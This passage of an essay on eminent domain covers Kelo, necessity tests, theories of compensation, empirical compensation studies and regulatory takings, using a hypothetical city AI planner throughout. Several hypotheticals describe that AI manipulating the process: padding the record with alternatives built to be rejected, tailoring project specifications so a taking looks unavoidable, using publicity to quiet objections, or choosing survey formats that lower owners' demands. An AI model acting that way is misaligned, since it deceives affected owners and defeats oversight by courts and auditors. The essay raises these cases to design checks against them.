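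Somin agrees with the institute about *Kelo* but thinks much less of the reforms. In *The Limits of Backlash* (2009), he argued that most of the new laws would restrict little, because they defined blight so loosely that almost any neighbourhood could qualify. He also found that most citizens didn't know what their state had done, which made it easy for legislators to pass laws that only looked strict. Planning Magazine's examples support him. Illinois lets officials consider a "lack of community planning", and Connecticut, Maine and Texas forbid only takings that are "primarily" for economic development. Florida is an exception, since it forbids officials to use eminent domain even against blight. The overall effect of the reforms is hard to measure. Some cities may have found other ways to redevelop, while others may have continued the same takings under a different label.

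Owners have asked the U.S. Supreme Court several times to reconsider which purposes justify a taking. In *Eychaner v. Chicago*, a chocolate company wanted a neighbour's land as a buffer between its factory and nearby homes, and the city condemned the land to prevent future blight. The Court declined the case in July 2021, although three justices wanted to hear it, one short of the four required. Thomas (2021) called for the Court to correct what he saw as its mistake.

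In *Bowers Development v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*, a county agency in Utica, New York, agreed to condemn a developer's lot so that a rival could have a car park for its medical building. A state court found that easing traffic and parking was a conceivable public purpose. *Brief of the Cato Institute and Professor Ilya Somin as Amici Curiae* (Brandt and Somin, 2025) supported the developer's request for U.S. Supreme Court review, which the Court denied without comment in March 2025. Levine Schnur and Wagner also criticize such takings, but in a symposium on the twentieth anniversary of *Kelo v. City of New London*, they argue that overruling *Kelo* would restrict local democracies when better procedures could address the underlying problems.

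### Asking why force is needed

Stevens and Thomas disagreed about which ends are public. In *The Economics of Public Use* (1986), the property scholar Thomas Merrill had proposed that courts look at the means instead, and ask why the government has to force a sale when it could buy. In a "thick" market, many owners have land that would do, so the government can find a willing seller. Merrill thought force was justified only in a "thin" market, where the government needs one particular property, or every property in a row, and an owner can hold out.

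Merrill expected governments to respect this limit mostly on their own, because condemnation involves hearings, appraisals and lawyers and usually costs more than an ordinary purchase where one is available. He wanted judges to review a taking more closely if the owners were strongly attached to their property, if a few private parties stood to gain a lot, or if the government had caused its own difficulty by passing up a thick market.

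The table compares his approach with the other two readings. The courts didn't base their decisions in these cases on his question, so the last column is an inference from the facts.

| Taking | Can the public use or own it? | Any public benefit? | Is force needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Berman*: a sound store in a slum district | Only the part kept for streets and schools | Yes | Perhaps, if the district had to be rebuilt as one |
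| *Midkiff*: ground under tenants' houses | No | Yes | Probably, since each tenant had one landlord to buy from |
| *Poletown*: a car factory | No | Yes | Perhaps, if no other large site would do |
| *Kelo*: the office parcel | No | Yes | Doubtful, since the plan built around a private club |
| Flood plan: 40 houses in the embankment's path | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is no workable detour |
| Flood plan: one pump station that would fit on any of 12 lots | Yes | Yes | No, if one of the other owners will sell |

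### A limit that excludes nothing

The broad reading, shown in the middle column, rejects nothing in the table. A court following *Kelo* asks whether officials could rationally expect some public benefit, and it doesn't subtract what the owner loses. An AI that maximizes total welfare already applies a stricter test, because it looks for the best total result. Any plan it chose for raising total welfare would therefore also count as justified under the broad reading.

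Suppose the city's AI finds that a retired couple live in a five-bedroom house, and that a family of six in a small flat would gain more from the house than the couple would lose. Stevens thought a single transfer like this, outside any wider plan, would make a court suspect a hidden private motive, but the AI has none. It could also combine 500 such transfers into a citywide housing plan with projections, alternatives and a public consultation, which would look much like the comprehensive plans that courts defer to.

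Kennedy's test is more useful against the people around the AI, such as a mayor or supplier who might tilt its objective towards a favoured developer. A written record of the alternatives considered would be weak evidence of good faith, because an AI can produce six carefully reasoned alternatives in an afternoon, including five designed to be rejected. But an auditor could rerun the planner with the developer's name removed or replaced by a rival's, which a court can't do with a city council. If the recommended site changed, that would be good evidence of favouritism. A planner that maximised welfare without favouring any developer would pass this test and still recommend taking the couple's house.

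Thomas's reading would stop the city from giving the house to the family, but it might not stop the city from keeping the house and renting it to them as public housing. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee a decent reason for a taking. In *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold*, a New York town took a family's land for a park with no facilities after the family planned a hardware store there, and the owners said the park was only a way to block the store. The U.S. Supreme Court declined that case too, and again three justices wanted to take it (Libertarian Guide, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear “Passive” Park Public Use Property Rights Case*). Thomas's reading can also be too strict, since it could prevent a taking for a privately owned factory that made the only treatment for the disease the floods spread. O'Connor's looser version would allow more, including takings for private utilities and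 perhaps for power lines built mainly for data centres, such as the Maryland project in Birle (2026), *Supreme Court urged to protect homeowners' property rights re data case*.

Merrill's question is the most likely to make an optimizer give up a plan it prefers. Suppose the AI wants the pump station on Taney's lot, where it would cost $50,000 less to run than on the lot of a neighbour who is happy to sell. Taney would lose $30,000 beyond the market price, so forcing the sale would raise the total by $20,000. The city is still not allowed to force it, because it can build the station on the neighbour's lot. The same applies to the retired couple if other large houses are for sale.

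The rule is not enough on its own. "Needed" is a matter of degree. If the neighbour's lot would cost the city an extra $5 million, most people would say the city needed Taney's. Someone must decide how much extra the public should pay to avoid using force, and if the AI sets that figure by asking what maximises welfare, the limit disappears again. Whoever defines the project also has a lot of control over which lots count as needed. A "pump station" fits on 12 lots, but a "pump station within 60 metres of the outfall, on ground above four metres" may fit only on Taney's. An AI that searched through specifications could find one that made almost any taking look unavoidable, so the city would have to settle its requirements before the AI started looking for land.

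AI may also undermine Merrill's confidence that governments would restrain themselves. If software can prepare appraisals and court filings for almost nothing, condemnation could become cheaper than negotiating with a willing seller. The resident with the rare antibodies is the only possible seller in a thin market, so a city could say that it needed force to get her blood. Merrill's extra scrutiny when owners are strongly attached to what is taken might help her, but the answer to his basic question doesn't depend on what the city is taking.

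### When to let the planner proceed

Any of these narrower limits will sometimes block or delay a good project. If a flood that would do $100 million of damage has a 1% chance of happening in any year, each year in court costs the city $1 million in expected damage, not counting deaths. The nine owners in New London fought for more than four years. A delay like that would let the 40 households stay in their homes longer, which has some value, but the people the embankment would protect might reasonably object to a judge with no training in hydrology holding it up.

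Courts have the most reason to defer on a project like this one, whose main benefit doesn't depend on a series of optimistic guesses. An embankment protects the houses behind it if it is properly engineered. New London's expected benefits depended on Pfizer staying, other firms following it, and people wanting hotel rooms and offices nearby. A court could defer on the embankment's purpose and still ask whether its route had to go through these 40 houses. Answering that need not take years if the AI has already estimated the cost of other routes and the owners' experts can rerun its calculations.

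Stevens deferred to officials partly because they were better placed than judges to make forecasts, and partly because he thought elected legislatures should decide what the public needed. A capable AI might well forecast better than either officials or judges, but nobody elected it, so only the first reason could apply to it. Its forecasts could also be checked in a way that a city council's seldom are. If an AI planner had forecast the jobs and tax revenue from a hundred earlier projects, a court could compare those forecasts with the results. Courts could then more easily require the "reasonable certainty" that Stevens thought unworkable, at least for projects similar to the earlier ones. If the planner had forecast 1,000 jobs each time and each project had produced 200, a court should give its next forecast very little deference.

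A government can also accept some risk of being wrong if it has to undo the taking when the purpose fails. *Texas Justices Limit Seizures Of Land Lacking Public Use* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court sided with a company that wanted to buy back land the state had condemned for a highway and was no longer using. A similar right could have let New London's former owners reclaim their empty lots once the plan collapsed. It would help the 40 households less, because their houses would be gone before anyone learned that the embankment was in the wrong place.

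## What does the taker owe, and can payment make a taking right?

The 40 households won't get their houses back, so the city owes them compensation. Under the Takings Clause, this is normally fair market value, which an appraiser can estimate from recent sales nearby without relying on anything the owner says. Owners therefore can't raise the figure by exaggerating their attachment or guessing how badly the city needs the land.

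But fair market value assumes a willing seller, and these owners aren't willing. An owner's subjective value is the lowest price at which she would sell freely. Nadler and Diamond (2008), in *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights*, point out that a homeowner who hasn't put her house on the market usually values it above the market price, or she would have sold it already. She may have built the kitchen herself or have friends next door. During the argument in *Kelo*, Justice Antonin Scalia told the city's lawyer that the city was paying "somebody who doesn't want the money", referring to an owner who had lived in her house all her life. Owners also bear expenses such as lawyers' fees and new curtains. Fennell, writing in the *Columbia Law Review Sidebar*, adds that a forced seller loses the chance an ordinary seller has of getting more than her lowest price.

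The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged the gap and left it in place. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), it treated the loss of an owner's special attachment as part of the "burden of common citizenship". Kanner (2011) quotes the phrase in *"Fairness and Equity," or Judicial Bait-and-Switch?* and argues that the law needs reform. The Court's position is hard to reconcile with the *Armstrong* principle, because only 40 households in the city would bear this burden.

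### A plan that passes at the wrong price

Suppose, in place of the earlier figures, that the 40 houses have a total market value of $8 million, their owners would not willingly sell for less than $12 million, and the embankment is worth $11 million to everyone else. If the city pays market value and compares only that amount with the benefit, it counts a gain of $3 million and goes ahead. But the owners lose $4 million, so the plan causes a net loss of $1 million.

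Economists have two standard tests for such a plan. The plan is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It passes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do pay. The table applies both tests, in millions of dollars. It treats everyone else as a single group and assumes that the owners divide any payment in proportion to their losses.

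| Gain to everyone else | Paid to owners | Everyone else's net gain | Owners' net gain | Total | Kaldor-Hicks | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 3 | −4 | −1 | Fails | Fails |
| 14 | 8 | 6 | −4 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| 14 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Passes | Passes |

Real governments can make the mistake in the top row. Macia, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, describes a county that took a family's home for a golf course and eventually sold the land to a university at a substantial loss. If officials had known what the home was worth to the family and had to pay that amount, they might have been less willing to take it.

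The mistake is especially likely when a government needs many adjoining lots. *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (Munch, 1976) explains that a buyer who wants houses scattered across a city can pick owners who are willing to sell at the market price, but a buyer who needs a whole row will meet some who aren't. If the government pays them all the market average, it pays less than the row is worth to its owners, so it takes too much land. The error is largest where owners differ most in what they would accept, which is also where voluntary purchase works worst.

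A collective optimizer that could estimate subjective value would avoid the top row. But it would have no particular reason to prefer the bottom row to the second. Compensation moves money from the treasury to the owners, so in a simple sum it cancels out and the two rows have the same total. The optimizer might favour paying owners who were poor, since an extra dollar would do them more good, but that would be a reason to help poor people whether or not the city had taken their houses.

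### Counting the cost of not paying

Frank Michelman, a law professor, gave a utilitarian reason to pay in *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), adding two costs to the utilitarian calculation. Demoralization cost is the harm done when people know that the losers went unpaid, including the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that others give up because they fear the same treatment. Settlement cost is the time, effort and money needed to agree on payments large enough to prevent this harm. It excludes the payments themselves, which only transfer money.

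Suppose a plan has a net gain B, a demoralization cost D and a settlement cost S. If the government goes ahead, it bears S if it pays compensation and D if it doesn't, so it should pay if S is less than D. It should go ahead only if B is greater than the smaller of the two. If B is 3, D is 2 and S is 1, building without paying leaves a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 and building with payment leaves 3 − 1 = 2, so the government should build and pay. If S were 2.5, it should build without paying. If B were only 0.5, it shouldn't build at all, even though the plan would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

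AI could change both costs. If software can value a loss and arrange payment for a few dollars, S falls, and many small claims that governments now ignore become worth settling. But an AI could also reduce D without paying anybody. *Uncompensated Takings* objects that, on Michelman's account, a government that can keep people content through secrecy or propaganda has no reason to compensate them. Michelman accepted that officials could sometimes avoid demoralization by keeping a case quiet, even when fairness "rather clearly requires compensation". In the example, a publicity campaign that cut D from 2 to 0.5 would make building without paying the best choice, since 3 − 0.5 is more than 3 − 1. This is a serious defect in a rule for a system that may be very persuasive.

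Michelman also offered a separate test of fairness. An owner who gets nothing should be able to see that consistently not paying in cases like hers carries less long-run risk for people like her than consistently paying would. This test is harder to manipulate because it depends on what the owner could accept if she understood the practice, so keeping her uninformed doesn't help. The 40 households could hardly accept a practice under which anyone might lose a whole house for nothing.

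### Who has to pay

Insurance would also reduce demoralization, and some scholars have concluded that owners should buy their own. *Uncompensated Takings* illustrates their argument with an owner who can spend $4,000 on an improvement worth $5,000 to her. There is a 50% chance that the government will take the property just after she finishes and have no use for the improvement. On average, the work produces $2,500 of value, $1,500 less than it costs. If the government will reimburse her for the improvement, she builds it anyway. A private insurer would charge her more as the risk rose, which would discourage her from building.

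The article replies that the total waste from government compensation is probably negligible, and that insurance leaves out a moral relationship. If someone walks out of a shop with a carton of milk and a bystander pays for it, the shopkeeper loses no money, but the person who took the milk has still acted wrongly. The same would be true if the shopkeeper had theft insurance. A house fire benefits nobody, but the city benefits from clearing the 40 houses, so it should pay for them.

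*Armstrong* requires the public to carry its own burden, which an AI would miss if it checked only the owners' final bank balances. It might persuade a charity to compensate them. The owners would then have the same money as if the public had paid, but the people behind the embankment would have got their protection for free.

It doesn't follow that payment is enough. Unlike the shopkeeper, who offered the milk at a price, the widow who would turn down $2 million hasn't put her house up for sale.

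### Leaving nobody worse off

In *Takings* (1985), the libertarian law professor Richard Epstein argued that the state may force exchanges on people only if each of them gets back at least as much as they give up. He also argued that the gains should be shared among everyone in proportion, so that nobody can use the state to enrich themselves at others' expense. Compensation need not be in cash. If a rule stops all the owners along a river from building private walls that push water onto their neighbours, each owner may gain as much from the others' restraint as she loses from her own.

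By this standard, $8 million is too little for the 40 houses, $12 million is the minimum, and the owners also have a claim to some of the surplus. Epstein applied the same reasoning to taxes and regulations, and concluded that the Constitution forbids much of the modern welfare state. Many readers will reject his theory for that reason, but they could still accept a narrower version that covers only the seizure of particular people's homes, where it is much easier to tell who lost what.

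The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that even full compensation would often not be enough. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he gives fear as one reason not to let people cross one another's boundaries whenever they compensate the victims afterwards. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid for the injury, you would worry about it even if you knew you would get the money. Most people who worried would never have their arms broken, so they would receive no compensation for the worry.

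Fear of a city's AI could be widespread. If each of 200,000 households would pay $20 a year to avoid worrying that its street was next, the total would be $4 million a year, compared with a one-off gain of $2 million from the embankment in the lower rows of the table. People in countries with eminent domain don't generally live in fear of it, but forced sales there are fairly rare and slow. An AI that searched the whole city every night for worthwhile takings could make them much more common. The AI would have to count the fear against its general policy, because no single taking would seem to cause much of it.

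Nozick's other objection concerns who gets the gains from exchange. Full compensation leaves the owner exactly as well off as before, which is the worst deal she would have accepted voluntarily. If the embankment is worth $14 million and the owners receive $12 million, the city keeps the entire $2 million surplus. In a free sale, the owners would probably have got some of it. Splitting the surplus equally, as in the bottom row of the table, would meet this objection, although no formula can determine what a real negotiation would have produced.

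He did allow some crossings without prior consent if the taker pays, particularly where people wouldn't fear them and finding or negotiating with those affected would be extremely expensive. The city knows where the 40 households live. Its best argument for force is that owners have reason to hide the lowest price they would accept, which is a different problem from the cost of negotiating with them.

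### What owners actually get

These theories assume that the government can work out market value correctly. Munch studied three large urban renewal projects in Chicago between 1962 and 1970, using sales in similar neighbourhoods to estimate the market value of 773 properties and comparing the estimates with what the city paid. Roughly, the owner of a $7,000 property received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 property broke even, and the owner of a $40,000 property might get two or three times its market value. The average payment was about 39% above market value, which hides the losses of people with cheap houses.

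She attributes this to the minimum number of hours a lawyer must spend on a court case, however little the house is worth. A poor owner couldn't afford to fight as well as a rich one, while the city could group similar cheap properties into one case. The size of the effect is uncertain, because errors in estimating market value could distort it. The $40,000 figure is also an extrapolation, since no property in her main comparison had an estimated value above $38,600.

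Chang (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, similarly studied 430 New York City properties whose owners settled between 1990 and 2002. He used about 80,000 sales to estimate how a property's features affect its price. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and fewer than 10% received roughly that value. Payments below 50% or above 150% of market value were common, which Chang blamed on inaccurate appraisal methods that were open to bias. Unlike Munch, he found no factor that predicted which owners would be paid well.

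Going to court doesn't seem to have been a reliable remedy. *An Empirical Study of Court-Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang, 2011) found that judges usually sided with the government. In all 27 cases where Chang could estimate the market value, the owner had claimed more.

A good AI appraiser could probably remove much of the random error that Chang found. It could also reduce the disadvantage that Munch described, if the owners had one too. If the city alone had one, it could prepare a strong case against every small owner at almost no cost, and that disadvantage might grow. Munch also points out that the threat of a taking can lower a property's value, because tenants leave and landlords stop making repairs. An AI that announced the embankment's route and waited two years could pay an accurate market price for houses that its own announcement had made less valuable.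 The appraisal should use the value the houses would have had without the plan.

Some takers pay more than the Constitution requires. Garnett argues in *The Neglected Political Economy* that scholars may have exaggerated undercompensation by looking at constitutional law instead of what officials do. Planners sometimes avoid places that people care about, as when Chicago moved its freeways in the 1950s to spare Catholic churches. Governments also pay relocation assistance, and they often settle above market value before a case begins. According to an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, homeowners in one county whose records she studied received an average of $40,529 towards a replacement house, nearly 45% of the sale price. One owner got $56,000 for his house and a further $85,500 to find somewhere else to live. We can't tell from one county how common such generosity is.

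Several states require a premium for homes. Michigan's constitution sets the minimum at 125% of market value for someone's main residence. Missouri requires 125% for homesteads and 150% for property that has been in the same family for at least 50 years. Indiana requires 150% for owner-occupied homes in some takings that transfer property to private owners. For the 40 houses, a 25% premium would raise the bill from $8 million to $10 million, and a city that expected an $11 million benefit would still make the losing trade. A 50% premium would raise the bill to $12 million, and the city would drop the plan.

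A fixed percentage can still be badly wrong for individuals. At 150% of market value, the widow whose house would fetch $400,000 gets $600,000, far below the $2 million she would refuse. Merrill has suggested a bonus of one percentage point for each year the owner has lived there. After fifty years, she would get the same $600,000. Lee, in *Just Undercompensation*, argues that percentage bonuses discriminate against the poor. A 25% premium is worth $25,000 on a $100,000 house and $250,000 on a $1 million house, and there is no obvious reason to think the richer owner is ten times as attached. A flat sum for each year of residence would avoid that problem, but it would still be a crude guess at what any particular owner had lost.

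None of these premiums helped the Pung family, whom the U.S. Supreme Court left with about $73,800 from the tax sale, far less than their house was worth. But the Court also set aside the judgment against the family and sent the case back so that lower courts could consider whether the county had conducted the sale fairly. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court says Michigan family may continue challenge after county took home* (2026) gives the family's lawyers' account. One of their co-counsel stressed in *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026) that the ruling covers tax sales and leaves the usual measure of compensation in place for eminent domain. An AI that could choose between legal procedures might therefore be able to choose what it owed. A city that wants a house for its embankment shouldn't be able to pay less for it by waiting for the owner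 to miss a tax payment.

### What people say they would need

Nadler and Diamond ran two experiments on what people want when they face a taking. In the first, 568 online volunteers imagined owning a $200,000 house that had been in their family for either two years or 100. The county wanted the land for a children's hospital, a shopping mall or an unstated purpose. It offered them a very similar house nearby and would pay all moving expenses, but it could force a sale if they refused.

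Only 19% would accept without extra money. About 36% wanted at least another $100,000, and 9% said no amount would be enough. Among those whose families had owned the house for two years, 5.2% refused at any price, compared with 13.7% of those whose families had owned it for 100 years. The average extra payment demanded was $27,200 in the first group and $75,500 in the second. The purpose had no clear effect on the price people demanded, but it did affect how right they thought the government was to ask them to move. On a seven-point scale, the hospital scored 3.71 and the mall 2.77.

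The second experiment, with 313 people, began with a similar offer from a private developer. This time 7% of the two-year owners and 23% of the 100-year owners refused at any price. Participants then learned that the deal had collapsed and the government would force a sale at market value. Their average rating of how fair the move was for everyone fell from 4.47 to 2.60 on a nine-point scale. Even two-year owners making way for a children's hospital tended to call the forced sale morally wrong. Some of the objection may have been about money, since the government's terms were also worse than the developer's.

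Researchers disagree about whether purpose or attachment matters more. Levine-Schnur and Wagner, in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*, cite a 2016 experiment by the political scientist Logan Strother in which a taking's purpose strongly affected people's attitudes, while the type of property and whether they imagined owning it did not. They think both purpose and attachment probably matter. Nadler and Diamond's results fit that view fairly well, since attachment influenced both price and moral judgment, while purpose mainly influenced moral judgment. A city that paid generously for property but took it for a bad purpose could therefore expect people to stay angry.

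The dollar figures are much less reliable than the differences between groups. In the first experiment, people who chose from a list of amounts demanded an average of $67,000, while those who wrote in their own figure demanded $32,000. If the layout of a form can double the answer, a city's AI could easily reduce what the city pays by choosing the layout that produces lower demands. And since nobody in the experiments stood to lose a real house, some who said no price was high enough might have changed their minds if offered real money.

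### Does having to pay restrain the taker?

Compensation might also protect people by making governments consider takings more carefully. Economists use the term "fiscal illusion" for the danger that a government that takes land without paying will treat it as free and use too much of it. On this view, having to pay $12 million makes the city recognize that the houses are worth that much to someone.

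Daryl Levinson, a law professor, challenged this in *Making Government Pay* (2000). A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes makes less profit, so it has a reason to cause less harm. Governments don't aim at profit, and the officials who choose a project don't pay for it themselves. They respond to political gains and losses, mostly votes, and money matters to them only when it affects those. If 200,000 households share a $12 million bill, each pays $60, and few will change their vote over it. The 40 owners may be much angrier, but compensation can calm them, so having to pay could make a bad taking politically easier.

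Levinson also noticed that a firm pays its costs and collects its revenue, but a city that builds an embankment doesn't collect money for most of the lives and houses it saves. If the city responded only to cash, making it pay full compensation could deter it from building even an excellent embankment. Paying compensation would make the city behave efficiently only if it also collected money for the benefits.

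Compensation still has some political effect, because a city that spends $12 million on houses can't spend it on schools. In *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?*, Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky (2016) tested how much difference payment makes, using 3,140 takings in Tel Aviv between 1990 and 2014. Israeli law let local governments take up to 40% of a parcel without compensation, and a 2001 court decision required full compensation when they took the whole parcel. If officials were mainly trying to save money, many takings should have stopped just below 40%, and takings of whole parcels should have become rarer after 2001. Takings didn't cluster below 40%. Takings of whole parcels fell for a while, but later rose above their earlier level. Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky conclude that planning needs and fairness explain the pattern better than a strict version of fiscal illusion. The temporary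 drop does suggest that officials noticed the new cost.

Public anger may restrain officials better than having to pay compensation does. Levine-Schnur and Wagner found that New York City's takings for economic development fell by 90% after *Kelo*, although New York State had not tightened its law and the ruling had confirmed the city's power. The property market also crashed a few years later, which could account for some of the fall. Still, the result fits Levinson's view that officials care more about voters than about what the government has to pay.

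### When money is cheap

An AI planner has neither shareholders nor voters, and how it responds to owing compensation depends on its objective. If it maximizes total welfare, compensation is only a transfer and hardly restrains it. If it has a fixed budget, compensation does restrain it, but also gives it a reason to underestimate what the owners deserve or to avoid people who can afford a good lawyer. Self-assessed prices would limit how far it could underestimate, but they bring their own problems.

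The AI might also be so productive, or control so much wealth, that $12 million is a negligible expense. A duty to pay then wouldn't make it look for a better route, and the city would need another rule, such as requiring the AI to show that no reasonable detour exists.

A taker's wealth has advantages for the owners, though. Governments defend market value partly because paying more would strain the budget and involve arguments about feelings. A very rich taker can't cite its budget, and it can mostly avoid those arguments by paying every household well above any plausible estimate of subjective value. This would also give the owners a share of the gains. If an AI took homes on a large scale, cash alone might not be enough, because thousands of displaced families with $2 million each would bid up the price of the remaining houses. The AI would do better to guarantee them comparable housing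 as well.

But a taker that can offer $1 million for a $200,000 house will seldom need force, because most owners will accept. Force would then fall mainly on people like the widow, whom money compensates least. If 5.2% of households would refuse any offer, as in Nadler and Diamond's two-year group, and each decides independently, a line of 40 households has about an 88% chance of including at least one that refuses.

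The AI could offer such a household something other than money. It could move the house, as Susette Kelo's supporters did, or let an elderly owner stay for the rest of her life. An embankment with a gap is useless, so letting her stay might mean building a temporary wall around her lot. If the wall costs $3 million and the AI can easily afford it, forcing her out seems hard to justify.

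## When does a restriction on use become a taking?

The owners of the 300 lots in the flood plan may get no compensation, because the city would only be forbidding them to build. To be paid, they would have to persuade a court that the ban was a regulatory taking, a rule that leaves the owner in possession but restricts use so severely that it counts as a taking. American courts have been trying for a century to explain how severe the restriction must be.

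### Coal under a house

The effort to define when a restriction becomes a taking began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon et al* (1922). In 1878 the company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to remove all the coal beneath it. Under the deed, the buyer accepted the risk that the ground would sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned anthracite mining that would cause houses, streets or public buildings to subside. When the company notified the Mahon family that it was about to mine under their house, the family asked a court to stop it.

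Justice Holmes ruled for the company. He accepted that government could hardly function if it had to pay for every loss of value that a change in the law caused. But he thought the size of the loss mattered, and this loss was almost total, because a right to coal is worth little if nobody can mine it profitably. He thought the public interest in a single private house was weak. The family could protect themselves by leaving when the company gave notice, and surface owners were asking for protection they had never bought. Holmes warned that "a strong public desire to improve the public condition is not enough" to excuse the public from paying.

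Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a rule against a dangerous use takes nothing, however much it costs the owner, because the state neither seizes the property nor uses it. If mining released poisonous gas, nobody would expect the state to buy the coalfield before banning the mine. Brandeis also objected that Holmes had measured the loss by looking only at the coal that had to stay in the ground, instead of comparing its value with that of the whole property. He pointed out that a landowner can't defeat a height limit by selling the air above 100 feet to somebody else.

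Holmes and Brandeis also disagreed about what Holmes called "average reciprocity of advantage". An earlier law had required neighbouring mines to each leave a pillar of coal along their boundary, and each mine gained some safety from the other's pillar. Holmes saw no such exchange here. Brandeis thought none was necessary when a law protected the public from danger.

Much of this depended on how dangerous the mining was. A brief for the city of Scranton had warned of disaster. The economist William Fischel later looked for evidence of it and found that the ground had sunk occasionally, that the damage was mostly cracked foundations, and that the mining companies generally paid for repairs. An AI planner would often write both the restriction and the estimate of danger that justified it, so people outside the city government would need to be able to check the estimate.

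### The tower over Grand Central

Courts decide most modern cases by applying *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had made Grand Central Terminal a protected landmark, and its owner wanted to lease the space above it for an office tower. The rent would have been at least $3 million a year after construction. The city's landmarks commission called a 55-storey tower on top of the station an "aesthetic joke" and refused to allow it.

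The owner lost, six to three. Justice William Brennan treated the question as "essentially an ad hoc factual inquiry", according to ELR's case summary, *Penn Cent. Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). He considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interfered with expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action. The owner could keep using the station as it had for decades and earn a reasonable return. The commission hadn't ruled out a smaller tower, and the owner could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in a passage reprinted in Princeton University's *Penn Central Trans. Co. v. New York City*, saw the issue as whether all the city's taxpayers or only a few owners should pay to preserve landmarks. The majority did not find this *Armstrong* principle decisive.

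Suppose each of the 300 lots is worth $100,000 with permission to build and $15,000 as a garden. The economic impact is an 85% loss for each owner and $25.5 million in total. No fixed percentage loss makes a restriction a taking. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on making bricks that allegedly cut the value of a Los Angeles property from $800,000 to $60,000. In *Formanek v. United States*, a loss of nearly 90% was enough for a taking.

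Expectations would vary from lot to lot. Someone who paid full price last year and has an architect's drawings has a better claim than someone who inherited a field and never meant to build. As for the character of the ban, the city will say, correctly, that it prevents harm, since a house on a floodplain can push water onto other people's land. The owners will reply, also correctly, that the city wants a reservoir and has picked their land for it.

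Most of the owners would probably lose, because courts applying *Penn Central* usually side with the government. Eagle, writing in the *Penn State Law Review*, argues that the parts of the test are individually incoherent and incompatible with one another. The city could still copy one feature of the New York scheme by letting the owners sell their lost building rights to developers on higher ground. If each right sold for $40,000, the loss would fall from 85% to 45%.

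### Where courts stop balancing

The U.S. Supreme Court has replaced the balancing test with a fixed rule for a few kinds of interference. Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building in Manhattan in 1971 with a television cable already running across its roof. State law required landlords to accept such cables, normally for a single payment of $1. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking. Karst (*Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan Catv Corp*, 1986) notes that judges then have no need to balance interests.

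*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this to temporary visits. California let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, according to NAHB's *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner’s Right to Exclude* (2021). That is about 4% of the hours in a year. Six justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out. They made exceptions for isolated trespasses and many health and safety inspections. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court’s Conservatives Turn to “Fauxriginalism” in Handing Business a Win Over Unions* objected that the majority had not followed constitutional text, history, or precedent.

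The other fixed rule concerns a total loss. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned permanent houses there to protect the coast. A trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already forbade the use. Justice Scalia wrote that the state could not avoid paying just by describing its rule as preventing harm. Officials can nearly always write such a description, so accepting it would only test "whether the legislature has a stupid staff". A city advised by a capable AI would always be able to produce one. South Carolina eventually bought the lots and sold them for building, so the state may have considered the danger less serious once it had to pay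 to avoid it.

These rules depend mostly on the kind of interference. If a city permanently fixed a matchbox-sized flood sensor to someone's roof, that would be a taking, while a ban that cost her neighbour $85,000 might not be. Although this looks perverse if the aim is to compensate people for their largest losses, an occupation is easy to prove, and the payment for a harmless sensor would be small. Having to pay would also make the city acknowledge that the roof belongs to someone.

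Governments therefore have a reason to describe what they do as regulation. In *United Water Conservation District v. United States*, the owner of a right to use water claimed that the federal government had physically taken it. A lower court treated the loss as regulatory, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. WLF's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), from a group that supported the owner, argues that treating such a loss as regulatory makes payment much less likely. The flood plan could also fall into either category. If the AI bans building and lets the river rise naturally, the 300 owners probably face the balancing test. If it opens a gate that regularly sends water onto their lots, they can say that the city has occupied their land.

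### A share of what, and for how long?

A percentage loss depends on what the court counts as the property. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987), the Court considered a later Pennsylvania law that made companies leave coal in place to support buildings. The companies lost all use of that coal, but it was less than 2% of the coal in their mines. This time the Court upheld the law, refusing to treat the supporting coal as a separate piece of property.

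*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) raised the same problem with land. Lawyers call it the denominator problem. A family owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one to pay for work on their cabin on the other. Local rules treated small adjoining lots with the same owner as one, so the family couldn't sell the empty lot separately. By the family's appraisal, that lot was worth $398,000 as a building site and $40,000 if nobody could build on it. But the two lots together were worth $698,300 under the rules, compared with $771,000 if the family could have developed them separately.

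| Restriction | Loss, counting only the restricted part | Loss, counting the whole holding |
|---|---|---|
| *Keystone*: coal that must stay in the ground | 100% | Under 2% |
| *Murr*: the empty lot | 90% | 9% |
| Flood plan: one of an owner's four equal lots | 85% | 21% |

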